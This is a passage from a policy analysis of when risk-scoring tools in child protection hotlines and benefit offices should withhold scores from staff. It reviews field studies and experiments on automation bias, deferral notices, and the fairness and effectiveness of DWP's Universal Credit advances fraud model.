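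A rule that hid the middle scores would do little harm or good, because these teams already ignored them. It would still show the very low scores of families with no local records, and the Douglas County teams found very low scores informative.

Teams noted when a score matched their view and moved on, but when it didn't, they usually explained the difference away. Some explanations were good. One team attributed a score of 1 to a probable lack of history, and another pointed out that the model had no information about a child's new injury. Other explanations were speculation. Several caseworkers assumed that the model used parents' criminal records, which it didn't, or blamed a high score on alcohol without knowing how much weight the model gave it.

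Eiermann and colleagues found no overall association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the staff handling that referral and proposed combining the two.

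Two changed decisions out of at most 207 don't show that the scores were worthless, because a tool can be useful without often changing a decision, and the trial found a benefit even though teams didn't follow the scores. The recordings also come from the first months of the tool's use, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them.

The timing of the score may explain part of the contrast with the trial. In Douglas County, a team was supposed to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before looking up the score. In the trial, the team looked it up after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. People who are still undecided can use a score as a reason to look at the file again, but they may treat it as a challenge to their judgment once they have made up their minds. The counties also differed in other ways that could explain the contrast. If timing does play a part,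 withholding a score matters less in a county that reveals scores late in the meeting.

Some referrals in Douglas County had no score because they arrived after 5 p.m., when the software had already run for the day. The teams guessed what the score would have been. They knew it was missing for a technical reason, but their guessing suggests that a blank field won't necessarily stop people from reasoning as if they had a number.

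The recordings were part of a larger trial. Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers with scores in that trial were slightly more likely to send high-risk referrals for investigation. Grimon and Mills note that the trial could not detect effects on what later happened to the children because of disruption from the pandemic and the way the county assigned scores.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

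A software fault in Allegheny County accidentally showed hotline staff false scores, which would be unethical to do on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova first used the fault to study how staff respond to errors. They later repeated the analysis with stronger methods in a paper with the same main title, credited to Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova.

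Some of the tool's queries for a family's data wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most were the same or close. Some of the remaining differences arose because the file had changed, for example when investigators identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

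The tool flagged a referral if any child on it scored 18 or more for the risk of foster care placement, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral. The fault also removed this flag from some referrals that should have had it and added it to a few that shouldn't.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. After its introduction in August 2016, they investigated 77 percent of referrals whose recalculated scores warranted a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. These figures exclude referrals that the law required the county to investigate.

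Yet among referrals with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, the odds would have been lower. These investigations also led to services for the family more often, which suggests that staff were right to be concerned. When the fault had removed a flag, staff investigated about as often as when the flag was displayed.

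This is probably because staff could still open the correct records. A worker who saw three earlier referrals in the file did not have to rely on a score calculated as if there were none. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. But the fault did not affect families at random, and those whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk in ways that the recalculated score missed. The comparison shows that staff used information other than the score, but it does not show that they would catch any given error.

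When a referral's score was too high, staff were generally only slightly more likely to investigate it, and these investigations led to services about as often as others did. The exception was the 41 referrals that wrongly received a flag, which staff investigated at a higher rate. Those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The numbers are too small to be sure, and Fogliato and colleagues treat the result as only a hint of automation bias. It makes sense, though, because staff had to go to a supervisor to close a flagged referral but not to investigate one.

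When the model has too little information for a reliable score, a county could still show staff the number, but it would not trigger the requirement for a supervisor's approval. This would remove the pressure on staff to agree with the score.

Allegheny County also withheld some scores by design. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the tool showed a score only when it had enough information, and that it showed one for 92.5 percent of referrals. Staff decisions on the other 7.5 percent would be more direct field evidence on withholding than anything else in these studies, but Fogliato and colleagues excluded those referrals because their study was about responses to displayed scores.

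### Racial gaps with and without scores

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, hotline staff investigated 68 percent of referrals that involved a Black child and 59 percent of other referrals. Afterwards the figures were 62 and 53 percent, so the gap was still nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen them strictly by score, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. They found no change in the gap after the tool arrived, whereas three studies listed by the county found narrower gaps.

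Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, interviewed caseworkers about their use of scores. Haim and Vaithianathan summarize the result as evidence that staff may strategically soften what an algorithm recommends. Fogliato and colleagues, however, found that staff responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race. The racial gap was smaller than under the tool alone because staff also relied on other information. These accounts are compatible because what caseworkers remember intending when interviewed can differ from what the county's records show they did.

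In the Colorado trial, scores seemed to narrow the racial gap in investigation rates. Without scores, the rate for Black children was 20 percentage points higher than for other children. The gap shrank mainly because teams closed more referrals about Black children with low scores. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these children came to more harm as a result. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

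If the effect is real, an agency has reason to be careful about hiding low scores based on good records, because those scores can spare a family an investigation that the team might otherwise have started out of habit.

### Whether staff can filter out bad scores themselves

A county could conclude from this research that it should show every score. Teams in the trial made better decisions when they could see scores, even though some scores must have been poor, and Allegheny County's staff were mostly not misled by scores that were too low. On this view, experienced staff already discount poor scores, and a withholding rule only deprives them of useful ones.

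The transcripts give reason to doubt this. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a caseworker question a score that matched the team's own view. Teams examined scores that disagreed with them, so they could miss an unreliable score that agreed. If a team is inclined to close a vague report and the tool shows a 2 because the family's records are in another state, nobody has a reason to object, and the team's mistake and the tool's mistake reinforce each other.

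Allegheny County's staff had a better chance of catching the error because they had the correct information in front of them. They would have had less chance if the records had been incomplete or had belonged to somebody else. A county should therefore ask, for each likely kind of error, whether a caseworker could notice it with the file and about 12 minutes. If so, the trial gives the county a fairly good reason to show the score. If not, the case for withholding it is much stronger. The county could find many of the referrals with errors that caseworkers would miss by checking the records, without hiding scores on all the cases that staff find difficult.

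This approach depends on conditions that not every hotline has. In the counties that tested hidden scores, teams discussed each referral, and staff could check the records themselves and reject what the tool implied. A single worker with a long queue may not have time to do either. In a benefits office, staff never open most of the claims that the model clears, so they have no chance to correct a score that is too low.

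## What people do when the system says it has no recommendation

In the Colorado trial, scores were missing at random, and the teams knew this. But when a tool withholds a score because the score is uncertain, staff may conclude that the case is difficult, that the family is probably fine, or that someone else will look into it.

Most estimates of what withholding achieves assume that a person who learns the system has abstained decides as she would if there were no model. Researchers take decisions that people made without a model and the model's predictions on the same cases, then calculate how accurate the two would be if each handled a share. The formula for the cost of a hand-over relies on the same assumption if an office takes its staff error rates, f and m, from ordinary decisions.

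### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on clinicians in nine U.S. states who treat acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty breathing. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these or none, and each has its own treatment, so a clinician makes three yes-or-no decisions for each patient.

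Each clinician worked through nine written cases in an online survey, drawn from a pool of 45 based on real patients. They assessed the first three without AI. For the other six, a model rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every rating. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some ratings, usually alongside ratings for the patient's other conditions. Before continuing, these clinicians had to pick the correct meaning of the message from three options. The correct option was that the tool might or might not predict that the patient had the condition, and that clinicians should make their own assessment.

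The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to hide. They hid 28, nearly all of them wrong. The table compares treatment decisions on those 28.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (condition left untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (needless treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
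| Cost per decision | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Showing clinicians wrong predictions led them to give more needless treatment and miss more conditions than they would have without AI. Withholding those predictions brought needless treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed as many conditions as those who saw the wrong predictions.

The last row shows the weighted error if half the patients have the condition and missing it is four times as bad as treating it needlessly. This is 0.5 × the false positive rate + 0.5 × 4 × the false negative rate, which for clinicians without AI is 0.20 + 0.62 = 0.82. Withholding recovers five of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost to the wrong predictions, but removes less than a fifth of the increase in weighted error. If only one patient in ten had the condition, the weighted error would be 0.48 without AI, 0.66 with the wrong predictions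 and 0.54 with withholding, so withholding would remove about 70 percent of the increase. An agency therefore can't judge a withholding rule by accuracy alone, or adopt another agency's conclusion without checking how common the outcome is.

A real tool would do worse than the one Jabbour and colleagues simulated, because it couldn't use the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. It would withhold more correct predictions, which would have helped, and show more wrong ones. To imitate an imperfect tool, the researchers made about 11 percent of the withheld predictions correct, but few agencies could build a tool whose withheld predictions are wrong nine times out of ten.

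The increase in missed conditions from 31 to 42 percent is statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62 to 55 percent is not. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of either difference. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two AI groups fairer, but the researchers tested each group only against the cases without AI.

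The researchers offer two explanations for the missed conditions. Clinicians may have read the message as "no diagnosis", even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible ratings may have come to mind more easily, leading clinicians to overlook the hidden one. Clinicians also rated cases with a withheld prediction as slightly harder than cases without AI.

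Experience with decision support tools may affect how people respond when the system withholds a recommendation. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, the false negative rate was 30 percent without AI and 43 percent when the AI withheld a recommendation. Among the 78 who had used one, the rates were 35 and 37 percent. This comparison was exploratory, and the study was too small to test it properly. The experienced group also included more men, older people and physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

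### What carries over to child protection

Closing a referral resembles leaving a condition untreated, since in both cases the person deciding does nothing further and may not learn of a mistake for some time. If hotline staff read a missing score as "nothing found", a withholding rule would lead them to close referrals about children in danger. A county should check for this effect before assuming that an empty field is harmless.

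The hospital design most closely resembles a hotline tool that scores each child in a household separately. Suppose the screen shows a 15 for a ten-year-old and a 12 for her brother, but no score for a baby born last month. The team may spend its time discussing the two children who have scores. When a tool gives a single score for the whole referral, there is no other score to draw attention away from a missing one, though staff could still misread the blank.

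The effect is probably not the same size in county teams. The clinicians worked alone on written cases with no patient waiting, whereas the Colorado teams discussed each referral and had to agree. A colleague who asks "why is there no score for the baby?" may be enough to prevent the mistake. Counties also have different habits, and a team that investigates whenever it is unsure might respond to a missing score with more investigations rather than fewer.

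### A study in which the notice helped

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from an earlier experiment. In it, 198 people judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images on which a model had deferred: a quarter with no message, a quarter with only a message that the model had deferred, a quarter with only the model's prediction, and a quarter with both.

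People judged images correctly 58.4 percent of the time with no message and 61.9 percent when they knew only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Also showing the model's prediction removed most of the gain in accuracy. On images the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

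Differences in design could explain why a notice helped here and did harm in the hospital study. The wildlife task had one question per image, so people never saw a partial set of answers. Looking again at a photograph can also reveal a distant gazelle, while rereading an ambiguous patient file may only confirm that it is ambiguous. The comparison also differed, because people in the wildlife study judged the images without a message after they had learned about the model and practiced with it, whereas the clinicians finished their three cases without AI before the researchers introduced the tool.

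The main wildlife results also don't separate missed animals from false alarms, so a shift like the clinicians' could go undetected. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise.

Both experiments support hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong, but their results differ on whether people then do better or worse than they would with no AI.

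### When it is costly to disagree with a score

A caseworker may follow a score she doesn't believe. If she closes a referral that the tool rated high risk and the child is later hurt, an inquiry will ask why she ignored the warning, whereas probably nobody will question a needless investigation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this pressure. The paper discusses judges and doctors, but the model also fits a child protection hotline.

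Suppose a needless investigation does harm a and wrongly closing a referral does harm b. The caseworker should investigate when the chance of harm to the child is above a/(a + b), which is 20 percent if a is 1 and b is 4. Suppose she also expects a personal penalty, k, if she closes a referral against the tool's advice and turns out to be wrong. When the tool recommends investigating, her threshold then falls to a/(a + b + k). If k is 5, the threshold is 10 percent, so she investigates families between 10 and 20 percent whom she would otherwise have rightly left alone. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this pressure can make even an informative recommendation worse than none.

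Their main example shows how a "don't know" option can help. In it, the danger to a child depends on two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The caseworker learns one from the phone call, the tool gets the other from the records, and the child comes to harm if the two add up to 1 or more. The tool could recommend closing the referral when its number is at most 1/2 and investigating when it is higher. Or it could recommend closing up to 1/3, investigating above 2/3, and return "don't know" in between.

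The error rates below follow from the example if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and any personal consequence is twice as bad as either mistake.

| What the tool can recommend | Errors without a personal cost | Errors with a personal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Close or investigate | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Close, investigate or "don't know" | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Consider a tool that can give only two recommendations, and a caseworker who faces no personal penalty. If the tool advises her to investigate, she still closes the referral when her own number is at most 1/4. The personal penalty lowers that limit to 1/8, so she investigates too often. When the tool says "don't know", she doesn't face that pressure and investigates only if her own number is above 1/2.

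Most of the improvement in the bottom row comes from the caseworker learning, from a "don't know", that the tool's number is in the middle third. The third option reduces errors by 4.2 percentage points without the personal cost and by 5.0 with it, so relief from pressure accounts for less than one point. The tool could do slightly better under pressure by recommending an investigation less often.

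Many hotlines show a score rather than a recommendation, and hiding a score takes information away from the caseworker. McLaughlin and Spiess's second example covers this case. In it, the chance of harm is the average of the records number and the caseworker's own number. Suppose the records number is 0.55, so the tool's score is 52.5 percent, just above the cut-off of 50. The caseworker should close the referral if her own number is at most 0.45. If she sees the score and faces a personal penalty equal to the harm of a mistake, she closes it only if her number is at most 0.12. If the tool hides the score and she assumes a risk of 50 percent, she closes it at 0.50 or below, which is much closer to the correct threshold of 0.45.

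The advantage disappears further from the cut-off. If the records number is 0.90, she should close the referral only at 0.10 or below, and hiding the score would lead her to close far too many. The argument therefore supports hiding scores only in a narrow band around the point where the agency would change its decision. In a county that considers a missed child four times as bad as a needless investigation, that point is 20 percent, not the middle of the scale.

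Unlike the reasons considered so far, this reason for withholding can apply even when the hidden score is sound. It also depends on staff assuming that a hidden score is borderline. If they assume it is low, as the clinicians may have done, hiding it would push them towards closing the referral.

McLaughlin and Spiess ran no experiment, and the pressure they describe varies between counties. It was probably weak in Douglas County for middling scores, which teams dismissed, and stronger in Allegheny County for flagged referrals, which staff could close only with a supervisor's approval.

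People can also misuse a score without feeling any pressure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another theoretical paper, covers people who treat overlapping evidence as independent. For example, a caseworker might read about three earlier referrals, become worried, and then see a score of 17 that rests largely on the same referrals. If she treats the score as new evidence, she counts those referrals twice.

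### Advice only when it is likely to help

A tool can also wait for a person's first answer and then give advice only if the advice is predicted to improve on that answer. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of committing a crime or missing a court date if released before trial.

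To decide when to advise, the researchers trained a second model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. It used the defendant's details, the risk algorithm's estimate and the person's own first estimate to predict which of the two estimates was closer to the truth. If it predicted that the algorithm's was closer, the person saw that estimate and could revise her own. Otherwise her first estimate stood, which happened in 63 percent of cases. The second model was right about whether advice was needed 74 percent of the time.

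| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between estimate and outcome | 44 points | 42 points | 38 points |
| False positives | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| False negatives | 36% | 42% | 51% |

People who received selective advice made the most accurate estimates of the three groups. Another group received advice on randomly chosen cases and did no better than people who always received it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases to advise on.

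However, false negatives rose here too. The researchers counted any estimate above 30 percent as high risk. At that cut-off, people with selective advice missed half of the defendants who went on to violate their release terms. About 30 percent of all defendants violated them. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error per defendant is 0.80 with no advice, 0.77 with constant advice and 0.78 with selective advice, so selective advice has no advantage over constant advice by that measure.

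The tool's silence can't have caused these misses in the way it may have in the hospital, because people had already given their final answers. The same order would be useful for a hotline. If the team records its decision before learning whether a score exists, a missing score can't influence that decision. But people may defend an answer they have already given, as Douglas County's teams often did.

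Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a rule that does not need a first answer. It compares how often people are wrong on similar cases with and without the model's advice, and shows the advice only where it reduces their errors. When spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent with it. With the rule, they were right about 81 percent of the time when it could show advice on up to 30 percent of emails. A rule that showed advice on the emails the model found most uncertain never did better than showing none. The model's uncertainty reflects how hard an email is for the model, not whether a person would do better without its advice.

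These figures come from combining decisions that people had made earlier. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran live studies with 545 people, in which either the rule chose when to show advice or participants asked for it themselves. Participants identified 80 percent of noisy images correctly when the rule chose and 77 percent when they chose for themselves, but there was no significant difference with emails. People followed the email advice 96 percent of the time when they had asked for it and 85 percent when it appeared without a request. A county could let staff open a doubtful score on request, but they might then trust it more than it deserves.

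### Effects on the scores that remain

Withholding some advice can change how people treat the rest. When Noti and Chen gave advice at random moments, people who received less of it followed it more closely. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on how expert people think they are.

The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. Some used a tool that always advised, and others used one that showed "No advice available." on two randomly chosen decisions. Instructions had explained that the second tool would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. Both tools advised on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 percent accepted this later advice if the tool had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38 percent if it had always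 advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that may be due to chance.

Confident people seemed to tire of constant advice, and occasional silence kept them paying attention to it. Withholding could have the same side benefit for a hotline with experienced staff, but only if the remaining scores are good. In this experiment, the advice was always sound. The researchers also did not measure whether withholding advice on a decision made that decision better or worse.

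Staff who receive deferred cases may also have difficulty because the cases they see are an unusual mix. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People classified the smooth galaxies correctly 72 percent of the time when half the images were smooth, but 62 percent of the time when 90 percent were smooth. After a long run of identical answers, people seemed to doubt themselves and switch, often wrongly.

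If fraud investigators react in the same way, they could accuse more honest claimants when nine out of ten claims in their queue are honest, because they expect to find more fraud. Sorting galaxies is very different from investigating a claim, and the participants received no feedback. But the result gives an office a reason to measure its reviewers' error rates on the queue they will actually have, rather than on a balanced set of training files.

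### The Dutch "1x1" mark

A signal that a case needs human review can also change its meaning before anyone reviews the case. This happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a checkbox labeled "1x1" that the authority's staff used to mark cases needing further assessment. The cases of people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return received this mark by default, before anyone had assessed them.

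Caseworkers at the national debt collection center had been wrongly told that a ticked box meant verified fraud. People with verified fraud had no right to a personal payment plan, so a parent who had made an honest mistake could lose the chance to repay in affordable installments because someone in another office had asked for a review of the file.

The mark was a checkbox rather than a model's abstention, but a deferral creates the same kind of record. If a benefits tool adds the code "R7" to claims it can't score, the reviewer may know the code means "wage records incomplete". Six months later, a debt collector who sees "R7" beside a name may assume the person was under suspicion. The clinicians had the explanation available throughout, but the debt collector may never have seen one.

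The same analysis also found that several divisions of the tax authority could add and change risk signals in a shared database under different rules, so caseworkers couldn't tell who had entered a signal or acted on it. An office that defers claims should therefore write the reason in words, record who added it and when, and remove it from other departments' screens once a reviewer has decided. Nobody appears to have tested these precautions as part of a withholding rule.

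### Choosing the wording and the training

No study appears to have compared, in a child protection or benefits agency, different notices telling staff that a risk score has been withheld, so the evidence for the options below comes from other settings.

| Choice | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| "The model defers to you", with a question to check understanding | Yes, on clinicians. They missed more conditions than without AI. |
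| A notice that the model deferred, without its prediction | Yes, on wildlife photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points. |
| "No advice available", after an explanation of the policy | Partly. Confident people accepted more of the later advice. |
| Asking for the person's answer first | Yes, on lay people with selective advice. Accuracy improved but misses rose. |
| Giving the reason for the missing score | No |
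| Naming the missing fact and where to find it | No, though users of another system asked for something similar |
| Practice cases with known outcomes | No |
| Telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect | No |

A short, neutral message is easy to misread. Caseworkers could take "No score" to mean no risk, and "the model defers to you" doesn't explain what information the model lacks. A hotline could instead write: "No score. The county has no records on this family before March. This does not mean that the risk is low." The team would then know which records are missing and could, for example, call the family's previous county.

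Such a notice also has to be true. If the county finds that children without scores later come to harm more often than others, it should say so in the notice, perhaps with the actual rate. Otherwise staff will have to guess the risk, and may guess too low.

Suggesting a next step may also make people more willing to use the system. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of a research assistant that replies "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. Some found this useful and honest, while one said that if it happened too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Users suggested that it could help them rephrase the question or point them to other sources. A hotline worker who sees only a blank may likewise turn to a worse substitute, such as guessing what the score would have been, as the teams in Douglas County did.

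Explaining the notice once is probably not enough. The clinicians had to choose its correct meaning before they could continue, and they still missed more conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training that stresses that a deferred condition is still a possible diagnosis. A county could build similar training from closed referrals with known outcomes. Staff would decide a set of these referrals, some with the score withheld, including several in which the child later came to harm, and then learn what happened.

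The same exercise could test the wording. A county could show staff referrals with the short notice, the longer notice or no score field, and compare how many of the harmed children they would have screened out with each version. It should assign the versions at random and vary their order, so that practice and tiredness affect all three equally. Old referrals can't reproduce the pressure of a live call, and the selective labels problem limits what can be learned from their outcomes, but the exercise could expose a badly misleading notice before it affects a family.

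## Referring a case without showing the score

Even a well-worded notice about a missing score reminds staff that a model was used on the case. A blind referral hides the model's role as well as the score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses blind referrals when it screens requests for Universal Credit advances.

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't pay their bills before their first payment arrives can request a repayable advance of up to the same amount. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It used to check everyone's circumstances face to face before paying, but fraud became a serious problem after it began taking requests online. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior civil servant, cites an earlier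 estimate of about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months.

### From request to decision

DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A request goes through these steps:

1. The model, which DWP trained on past requests, uses details of the claim to estimate the chance of fraud.
2. If the score is above a cut-off, DWP holds the payment and refers the request to a caseworker.
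3. DWP adds a control group to the caseworkers' queue, a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk.
4. The caseworker reviews the request without seeing a rating or knowing whether the model referred it, then approves or refuses it.
5. DWP feeds the decisions back into the model.

The default is payment, usually on the same day if no fraud control has flagged the request. DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model rated high risk and a caseworker then approved. Other fraud controls cause the same delay. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which matters to someone who has asked for money to buy food. It also leaves out honest people whose requests caseworkers refused. They can appeal or make another request, and a refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit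 claim.

### What hiding the score prevents

People who see a number first tend to adjust their judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who saw "92 percent" beside a request might read an honest mistake as a lie. If she sees no number, she has to find the evidence in the file. Nobody can later ask her why she ignored a high score, so she doesn't face the pressure that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. The agency also doesn't need to work out which scores are unreliable, because it hides them all.

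The model still determines whose payment stops during a check. If two people make the same mistake on their forms and the model refers only one of them, only that person has to find documents and risk a refusal.

The caseworker also knows that the request was selected for review. If she therefore expects fraud, she may read an ambiguous bank statement as evidence of it. The control group should weaken this expectation, because some of the requests she sees were selected at random, but the effect depends on their share of the total, which DWP does not publish. DWP also doesn't appear to have tested whether the blinding works. A simple test would be to ask caseworkers to guess which requests the model had referred. If they guessed much better than chance, they would be picking up clues from the files.

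### What the control group measures

The control group lets DWP see the outcomes of some requests it would otherwise have paid without a check. In a hypothetical example, the model rates 10,000 of 100,000 requests as high risk, and caseworkers review a random 1,000 of those and a random 1,000 of the rest.

| | All requests | Reviewed | Refused | Estimated fraud among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
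| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Low risk | 90,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 1,440 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 76 | 2,040 |

Caseworkers refuse 6 percent of the high-risk requests. The estimate for all requests is about 2 percent, so checking high-risk requests finds 2.9 times as much fraud as checking the same number at random. The share of fraud the model catches is the share of requests it refers multiplied by this ratio, here 10 percent × 2.9, or 29 percent. It still misses 1,440 of the 2,040 fraudulent requests.

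DWP's ratio is also 2.9. DWP describes the comparison sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If that meant a half-and-half mix, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the sample's fraud rate would be half the high-risk rate even with no fraud in the low-risk half. In the example, the ratio would be 6 percent divided by 3.8 percent, or about 1.6. DWP must therefore have weighted the two halves to match the full population, or drawn the same fraction of each group. It should explain how it combined the groups, because the method can nearly double the result.

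A ratio also doesn't show how many honest people the model delays, and DWP has not published the share of referrals that caseworkers refuse. That number can only be guessed at roughly from DWP's other figures. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances total between nothing and £60 million a year, or at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. If the share of requests is similar, then even at the top of that range about 22 percent of high-risk requests (2.9 times 7.5 percent) would involve fraud or error, and nearly four in five would be honest.

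Hiding the scores from caseworkers makes the comparison fairer. If they knew which requests the model had rated high risk, they would probably examine those more closely and refuse more of them, and the ratio would rise even if the model had not improved. Even so, the ratio measures what caseworkers refuse, which is not quite the same as fraud.

In the example, 984 of the 1,000 low-risk people in the control group are honest as far as the caseworkers can tell, and DWP has delayed their money to learn about its model. An office should therefore make the group no larger than it needs for a useful estimate. The size it needs depends mainly on how rare fraud is.

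Another DWP program shows why a random comparison is useful. Targeted Case Review uses simple rules to pick existing Universal Credit claims that seem likely to be wrong. According to the National Audit Office, reviewers found errors in 20 percent of the claims they checked in 2024–25, compared with 24 percent in a random sample. If the two sets of reviews were equally thorough, the targeting did worse than random selection. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, with staff making all decisions.

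### Small savings

Schofield told Parliament that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused. That is roughly £700 per refusal. DWP can't separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the model has saved more than it cost.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questions whether the tool is proportionate given such limited gains. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), DWP replies that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "Real people always make the final call". Neither point resolves her concern, because a tool can beat random checks and still find too little fraud to justify the checks on honest people.

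DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud. This could be true, because direct savings don't include any fraud that the model deters. But the department's yearly estimates of this fraud overlap too much to confirm it. They were £20–85 million for 2021–22, the last financial year before the model came into use, and £0–60 million for 2024–25. Schofield concedes that DWP has no formal program of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The control group could provide at least a rough estimate of the fraud that caseworkers can detect.

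### Who gets referred

The July 2025 assessment compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often caseworkers then refused those requests. A figure of 2 means a group's rate was twice that of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Rate of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
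| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The unusual figure for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1 percent of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers refused those referrals little more than half as often. DWP accepts that the model works less well than expected for these groups.

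The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers refused about the same share of the referred requests from each group. Fraud may be more common among requests in the names of non-UK nationals, though DWP notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Honest non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to have their payment held. If caseworkers are more suspicious of foreign claimants, their refusals will make the model look more accurate for that group than it is. Hiding the score does not prevent this, because age and nationality are presumably visible in the file.

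DWP treats a result as good when both figures are above 1 or both are below 1, which is too lenient. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, but caseworkers refused couples' referrals only 0.24 times as often. That suggests the model refers far too many honest couples, yet the result passes because both figures are below 1.

The assessment has no figures for most characteristics that British equality law protects, including race, sex and disability. DWP collects this information through an optional questionnaire and analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of people answer, and too few of the people referred as high risk did. DWP is reasonably worried that people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination"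 while treating the lack of data as an excuse. *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, in Computer Weekly, reports that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP said at the time that it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

### Retraining and outside scrutiny

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" due that year would detail the changes. DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment on July 10, and the committee published the letter in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

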